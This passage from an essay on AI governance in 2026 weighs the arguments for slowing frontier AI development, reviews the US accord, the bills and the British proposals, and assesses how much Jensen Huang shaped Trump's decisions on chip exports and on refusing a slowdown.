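The strength of this reasoning depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a country values slowing down together at 3, winning the race at 4, and an AI catastrophe at −20, and that only racing can cause the catastrophe. If the risk is 10%, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 on average, less than the 3 from keeping it. If the risk is zero, breaking it is worth 4. With these numbers, a government would want to keep the agreement if it believed Hinton and break it if it believed Huang. Hinton's expectation that countries will eventually cooperate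 therefore relies on their leaders sharing his view of the danger.

Each government would still want proof that the other was complying. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but the trend Kaplan describes also makes cheating easier to hide, because more efficient algorithms let a country do more with a smaller site.

Amodei thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions without an agreement, because it is ahead and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten export controls, the rules on which chips may be sold abroad. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate.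 If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing to China.

Both can be right, depending on the length of the delay. A delay of two to five months might fit within the American lead, but one of many years wouldn't. It's unclear whether Amodei's extra year or two would fit. That delay would be safer if Chinese companies depend partly on copying American models, because slower American progress would leave them less to copy.

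### Would patients wait longer for cures?

Amodei accepts that delay has a downside. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, answers worries about delay with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if careless development caused a disaster that led governments to stop AI for years. If a ten-year stop had more than about a 4% chance of happening (5 months ÷ 120 months), a five-month delay that prevented it would bring the cures sooner on average. But the argument works only if the disaster and the long stop are both reasonably likely and the slowdown would prevent them.

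Patients would also lose less from a waiting period than from a general slowdown, because it restricts only the use of new models to build other models. A hospital or a drug company could use the new models immediately.

### Would the leading companies entrench themselves?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Their suspicion would be reasonable even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in its own proposal. Companies legally allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI could also discuss prices, or agree on standards that a new competitor couldn't afford to meet.

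A speed limit doesn't have to favour the leaders, though. If it applied only to the most capable models, smaller companies could catch up while the leaders waited. The leaders are more likely to gain an advantage from expensive testing and paperwork, which large companies can afford more easily, and from writing the rules themselves. A government could reduce both advantages by setting the limits itself and exempting companies far behind the frontier. The companies would then need no exemption from competition law, because they would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement.

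Amodei partly answers this objection in his November essay. He wants the government to license outside testers, states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company seeking only protection from competitors and courts would probably not ask to remain liable.

### What have governments done since September?

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules, as *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead,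 project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more positive because the accord recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed.

The letter that Hinton signed with about 400 other scientists followed on 13 October. It called for an international body to contain AI, and such a body could eventually do what Amodei's third step requires. But the body doesn't exist yet, and it could slow AI only if governments gave it power over their own companies.

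Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major bills that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would affect speed. The White House accord, the letter and a British proposal are included here for comparison:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would it slow AI? |
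|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No |
| Scientists' letter | Published | Only if governments create the body and give it powers |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Only by blocking particular models, since it sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | It would delay releases, because advanced models would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if the government used its power to limit how fast capabilities grow |
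| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Not as outlined so far |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei and Hinton want. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. However, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times by then, so those measures would first apply to models that could handle tasks about 32 times as long as today's.

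Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November and plans to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Countries could agree to all of these without slowing AI development. The independent checks might still help a later agreement on speed, because governments would already have some practice inspecting AI companies.

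American voters seem to want slower progress. An AP-NORC poll quoted by josefely found that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast and only 8% think it is too slow. Legislation has largely stalled, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. They will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto, and he has rejected calls for a slowdown.

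## Does Huang's access to Trump shape US policy on AI?

Huang can speak to Trump privately, and there is good evidence that he changed the president's decisions on chip sales to China. The evidence is much weaker that he caused Trump's refusal to slow AI development, the policy that matters most to Hinton. Trump was removing rules on AI before the two men met.

### How close are they?

In the June interview where he mentioned calls "in the middle of the night", Huang said Trump had only ever talked to him about jobs, industry, national security and "winning". Boak traces the friendship to a dinner in 2025 at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. In May 2026 Trump took Huang to Beijing on a state visit. Semafor reported that Huang had not planned to go and had discussed with Trump how his presence could attract unwanted scrutiny. Trump then saw reports that Huang wasn't coming and called him.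 Huang flew to Alaska, where the president's plane picked him up.

Investigators from two committees of the House of Representatives questioned Huang under oath on 1 December. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*, reports that he named Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as his main contacts in the administration, and said he had spoken to Trump a handful of times in a year, usually by telephone. That is less contact than the June interview suggests, though both accounts could be true. It may still be enough to shape policy, since he and Trump could settle a large question in one call.

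Outsiders will find it hard to learn what Huang and Trump said to each other. Huang usually took the president's calls in private, and he routinely deletes his messages. He couldn't recall whether he had deleted any from Trump or Lutnick. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) also reports that White House lawyers sent his team guidance before he testified, and that the four lawmakers present were dissatisfied with his answers. If Huang did ask Trump to reject a slowdown, there may be no record of it, so the lack of direct evidence is a weaker reason than usual to think he didn't.

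Nvidia has also given $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. Huang testified that the White House had asked for the company's support, but that Trump himself hadn't made the request. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Huang had time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago but not to appear before a Senate committee.

### The call on stage

Trump made his relationship with Huang public when he called the All-In Summit on 14 September. The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that he dismissed the dangers of AI as a "hoax" on the call and said "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". Huang told Trump he had seen through the complexities of the issue.

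Huang's own remarks that day were milder. The Straits Times reports that he called Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, courageous, and said organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. He complained that the panic had created a false choice between speed and safety. His praise for Coxon suggests that he did not believe the whole thing was a hoax. Trump also spent part of the call criticising states that refuse permits for data centres, which he called "the oil of the next 20, 25 years".

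The call shows that Trump and Huang publicly agree about a slowdown, but not who persuaded whom, because Trump had formed his opinion before the call.

### Huang's return to Nvidia

Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a woman whom US intelligence suspects of working for China. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese agent, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. *Trump backed Jensen Huang until the end* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Trump telephoned Huang two days before he resigned and urged him to fight for his job.

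Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump asked the vice president, JD Vance, to talk to Huang. Vance then worked to get Nvidia's board an assurance that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security, and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. Trump said he had first checked with the attorney general and the head of intelligence.

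Trump claimed the credit, saying he had "convinced" the board because he feared China would recruit Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump feared China would 'hire' Jensen Huang* (2026). He may have exaggerated his role. Huang's friends in business had also been lobbying since the day he resigned, and Trump himself said the fall in Nvidia's share price had made the board easier to persuade.

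The episode is mainly evidence of Trump's influence over Nvidia, though it also shows how much Trump values Huang. Huang now owes Trump a favour, which gives him a reason not to contradict the president.

### Comparing what Huang wanted with what Trump did

To show that Huang influenced a decision, one needs some reason to think Trump would otherwise have decided differently, as well as a match between what Huang wanted and what Trump did. A decision on which Trump changed his mind is therefore better evidence of influence than one on which he agreed with Huang all along.

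Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Huang influences Trump on a given subject. If Trump would refuse a slowdown 95% of the time without Huang's influence and 99% of the time with it, a refusal raises that chance only to 51%. If Trump would reverse his own ban on a chip 20% of the time without Huang's influence and 70% of the time with it, a reversal raises the chance to 78%. These numbers are only examples, but they illustrate why the decisions in the table deserve different weights.

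| Decision | What Huang wanted | What Trump or his officials did | Evidence that Huang caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 chip, 2025 | To sell it to China | Stopped sales in April, then allowed them for 15% of the revenue | Good: a reversal after Huang's campaign |
| H200 chip, December 2025 | To sell it to China for a low fee | Allowed sales for a 25% fee | Good: Huang testified that he and Trump bargained over the fee |
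| Chip diversion, May to November 2026 | No request on record | Trump approved a crackdown three times, but the Commerce Department had not acted by 11 November | None |
| Controls on US models, June 2026 | Clearly defined risks before any controls | Put export controls on Anthropic's latest models and set up voluntary screening | None, and it went partly against him |
| Chinese open models, July 2026 | No restrictions based on imagined dangers | Officials threatened sanctions | None, and it went partly against him |
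| Slowdown, September 2026 | No slowdown | Refused one | Weak: public agreement |
| "AI Force" and AI czar, September 2026 | No new laws | Announced both, and promised to rely on existing law | Weak: similar views |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies responsible for their own safety | Agreed voluntary standards with six companies | Weak: Nvidia was one of the six |
| Talks with China, November 2026 | A promise not to use AI against each other | Said both sides wanted "joint guardrails" | None |
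| Government stake in Nvidia, December 2026 | Sceptical of the idea | Still considering it | None |

### Chip sales to China

For several years the US has limited the chips that companies may sell to China, because it fears China would use them for advanced AI and its armed forces. Nvidia designed weaker chips, including the H20, that complied with the rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 too.

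Huang then began a long campaign to reverse the decision. According to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, an extract from a New York Times account, he travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted allies in the White House. The administration later let Nvidia sell the H20 again, after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from such sales.

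*Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) reports that Huang met the president on 3 December 2025. Trump approved H200 sales to China the same month. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing The Information, reports intense lobbying by Huang before the approval. The H200 is more powerful than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell chips.

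Huang has since described the bargaining, and his account is better evidence of his influence than the timing alone. Trump asked for 50% of the proceeds, Huang thought that was too much and suggested 15%, and Trump decided on 25%, closer to Huang's figure than to his own. For every $1 billion of sales, Nvidia keeps $250 million more than it would have under Trump's opening demand.

Only Huang's account of this conversation is public, and Trump may have asked for 50% expecting to get less. But Huang gave the account under oath, and it helped his critics. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat at the hearing, said the testimony showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale".

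The bargaining shows that Huang affected the price. It is less certain whether Trump would have allowed the sales without him, since Huang testified that Trump already saw them as an "opportunity for the United States". But *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Huang had largely convinced both Trump and Lutnick that the sales were good for national security. He argued that China would develop its own chips more slowly if it could buy older American ones, and would stay dependent on the United States. This report and the reversal over the H20 make it likely that he also influenced the decision to allow the sales.

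Nvidia gained less from the decision than Huang had hoped. The Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export licences, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. But in May Semafor reported that Nvidia had not sold any. By November chips were piling up in Hong Kong because China's government was withholding its own approval, according to Stanciuc, and Nvidia said it had stopped selling them to China. Huang had called the chance to compete there "a big gift", and estimated that the market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year.

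Huang's influence on policy is best documented in these decisions, which may also have weakened the case for the slowdown Hinton requested, without Huang having to argue against it. If American chips help Chinese companies catch up, the American lead that Amodei is relying on shrinks, and a slowdown becomes harder to defend.

### Decisions that went against Huang

Trump has also approved measures that could hurt Nvidia's sales. Caputo and Curi report that in May, August and November 2026 he authorised action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Several senior officials went to the Oval Office on 5 November to ask for the November action. Trump phoned Elon Musk, who supported the officials. Lutnick warned that the action would start a trade war, but Trump approved it.

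Nearly a week later, the Commerce Department still had not acted. The officials blamed Lutnick, and one said Lutnick had previously met Trump alone to change Trump's mind. The story relies on six unnamed sources. A Commerce spokesperson denied its claim that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confronted Lutnick.

If the story is right, it counts against the simplest version of Hinton's warning, that Trump does whatever Huang wants. If he did, he would be unlikely to approve the crackdown three times or ask Musk for advice on it. But the delay suited Nvidia, so Huang's contact with Lutnick could matter as much as his contact with Trump. There is no public evidence that Huang asked Lutnick for the delay.

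*3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He said Nvidia had followed the export rules. Two days earlier, he had told the House investigators that neither senior Chinese officials nor the woman in the November reports had ever asked him to oppose tighter controls or lobby Trump. He also denied talking to her about his conversations with Trump.

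In June the administration took Anthropic's latest models off the market by putting export controls on them. Trump also signed an order for the government to screen new models before release, on a voluntary basis. Huang objected politely, saying that national security should always come first but that officials had to be "very specific about the risk" before setting export controls. Trump was evidently willing to restrict a frontier model when his officials considered it a security risk, whatever Huang thought.

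The administration has also taken a harder line than Huang might like on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. In July Huang urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict AI because of dangers that had not materialised. He said he feared the administration could overreact. Axios reported in the same article that Bessent had threatened sanctions against Chinese companies over "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Another official, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's technology in this way, probably using Nvidia chips.

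The pressure continued in September, when three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). But threats and accusations are weaker than a ban, and these came from officials rather than from Trump, who might still side with Huang if he had to decide.

Another disagreement, over government ownership of shares in AI companies, could become more serious. In June Huang doubted the idea, saying he wasn't sure "what they're trying to achieve". In early December Trump said he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia, and "maybe I should do it". If he did so over Huang's objections, it would show the limits of Huang's influence. It would also give the government a larger financial interest in chip sales than it already has through the 25% fee.

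### The refusal to slow down

In September, Trump's statements about regulation were close to Huang's. Huang told the Dreamforce conference on 15 September that no new laws were needed. On 19 September, Trump announced plans to create an "AI Force" and appoint an adviser, or "AI czar", without explaining what either would do. He wrote that the government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, and that it could look for "BAD" using existing criminal and civil law.

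But Huang wasn't the only person giving this advice. *Trump says he will create ‘AI Force,’ name AI czar* (2026) reports that David Sacks made the same argument on 16 September. Sacks, an investor, had been Trump's AI czar until the spring and still advised him from outside. He said developers should be responsible for the safety of their products, and could be liable if something went wrong. Trump could have taken the idea from either man, or already held it. There is no report that Huang asked for an AI Force or a czar.

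The White House accord of 29 September also fits Huang's preference for leaving safety to the companies. Nvidia signed it along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", and the companies promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems. Huang sat beside Trump and said that "safety is how trust is earned". Trump called the accord "morally binding".

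Yet the accord only partly matches what Huang had asked for. Basu notes that it mentions possible future "laws or regulations", although Huang had said two weeks earlier that none were needed. Amodei signed it too and called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as the solution. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). People who disagree could accept a text this vague, so Huang's signature doesn't show that he shaped it.

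The order of events is the strongest reason to doubt that Huang caused Trump's refusal. Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order to remove barriers to American AI development. He first met Huang on 31 January, according to *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* (Spiering, 2026).

Huang may still have strengthened a view that Trump already held. Spiering's sources say that Huang and Sacks were among the first technology leaders to explain to Trump how the US could compete with China, and that they proposed removing obstacles to faster development. Trump liked their optimism. Perhaps their agreement is why Trump listens to Huang, rather than a result of Huang's access.

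Trump can also influence Huang. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Huang began calling data centres "superintelligence factories", as Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls data centers 'superintelligence factories'* (2026) reports.

In July 2025, Trump said he had wanted to break up Nvidia until he learned about Huang and the company's dominance (Nolan, 2025, *Trump says he wanted to break up Nvidia*). He told this story to an audience at an AI summit, so it may be weak evidence. Even if it is accurate, it concerns how Trump treats one company and doesn't show that Huang changed Trump's view of the danger from AI.

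### Other reasons Trump might have

Even without Huang, rivalry with China would give Trump a reason to reject a slowdown. He said on the All-In call that resistance to AI could come from "political people" or from China. But people have used the same rivalry to argue both for and against selling chips to China. Trump therefore needs advice on which policy would help the United States win, and an adviser like Huang could have a real effect on that choice.

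The economy may shape US policy on AI more than Huang's access to Trump does. Spiering writes that Trump has staked much of his economic legacy on AI. During Huang's Senate hearing, Trump wrote that he didn't want "to be presiding over a Financial Collapse". Technology shares had fallen in September when the heads of AI companies called for slower progress, and a president who watches the stock market would notice that without Huang telling him.

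Money from other technology executives could also have influenced Trump. The Straits Times reported that MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fundraising committee, got some of its biggest individual donations in 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, the same amount that Nvidia gave for the ballroom. But OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had endorsed slower progress, and so had Musk. Trump accepted Musk's advice about chip diversion in November but rejected his view on the slowdown in September. Wealth and access can get people a hearing, but they don't explain which rich allies Trump listens to.

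Trump was probably not trying to please voters when he refused a slowdown in AI development only weeks before the midterm elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken between 17 and 20 September, 55% of respondents said a slowdown would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Trump doesn't completely reject safety measures, either. He and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement, according to Voice of America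 (2026) in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

This is hard to reconcile with calling the dangers of AI a hoax, unless Trump was thinking only of weapons and misuse. It doesn't clearly contradict Huang, who had said in May that countries should agree not to use AI against each other. Trump came home from China shortly before Nvidia reinstated Huang, so the talks probably took place while Huang was out of office. That timing means little, because the US had announced a dialogue with China on AI in September, when Huang still had his job.

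### Hinton's complaints about Trump

Hinton's remark that Huang "has Trump's ears" was narrower than what he had said in an earlier CNN interview. He said then that the technology lobby wanted no regulations and "seems to have got to Trump on that", and he called Trump's attempt to prevent regulation "crazy". His comment about the lobby cautiously suggested that a whole industry had influenced Trump's position.

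Hinton was fairer to the industry in that interview than the remark suggests. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Sounds Alarm on Trump’s ‘Crazy’ Tech Strategy* reports that when asked why technology executives resisted limits, he guessed that they didn't want to give up a lot of money for the sake of "a few lives", but added that they might also believe AI would do a lot of good. He gave the example of driverless cars, which he said would kill some people but far fewer than human drivers do.

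By September the lobby Hinton had described was divided over a slowdown, so it could no longer have "got to" Trump with a single position. Hinton's shift in focus from a whole industry to one chipmaker fits this division. It also makes his point easier to check, and the access he described is real.

In October Hinton said that Trump knew "almost nothing" about AI and argued that the president's use of the word "superintelligence" reflected a misunderstanding, IBTimes UK reports. Hinton has a point about the word, because superintelligence does not exist yet, but Trump might simply prefer a more impressive name. Trump gave a better example of misunderstanding AI when he said at the launch of a government AI tool, without giving evidence, that it could not, "in theory, be hacked into".

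Even if Hinton is right that Trump knows little about AI, that wouldn't determine which advisers Trump believes. Trump has heard the case against Huang's view from Amodei, who was at the White House on 29 September, and from Musk, whom he consults. He prefers Huang's view, probably in part because it supports the economic policy he had already chosen. If so, persuading Trump to distrust Huang would do little for Hinton's cause unless Trump also came to believe that a slowdown wouldn't damage the economy or let China win.
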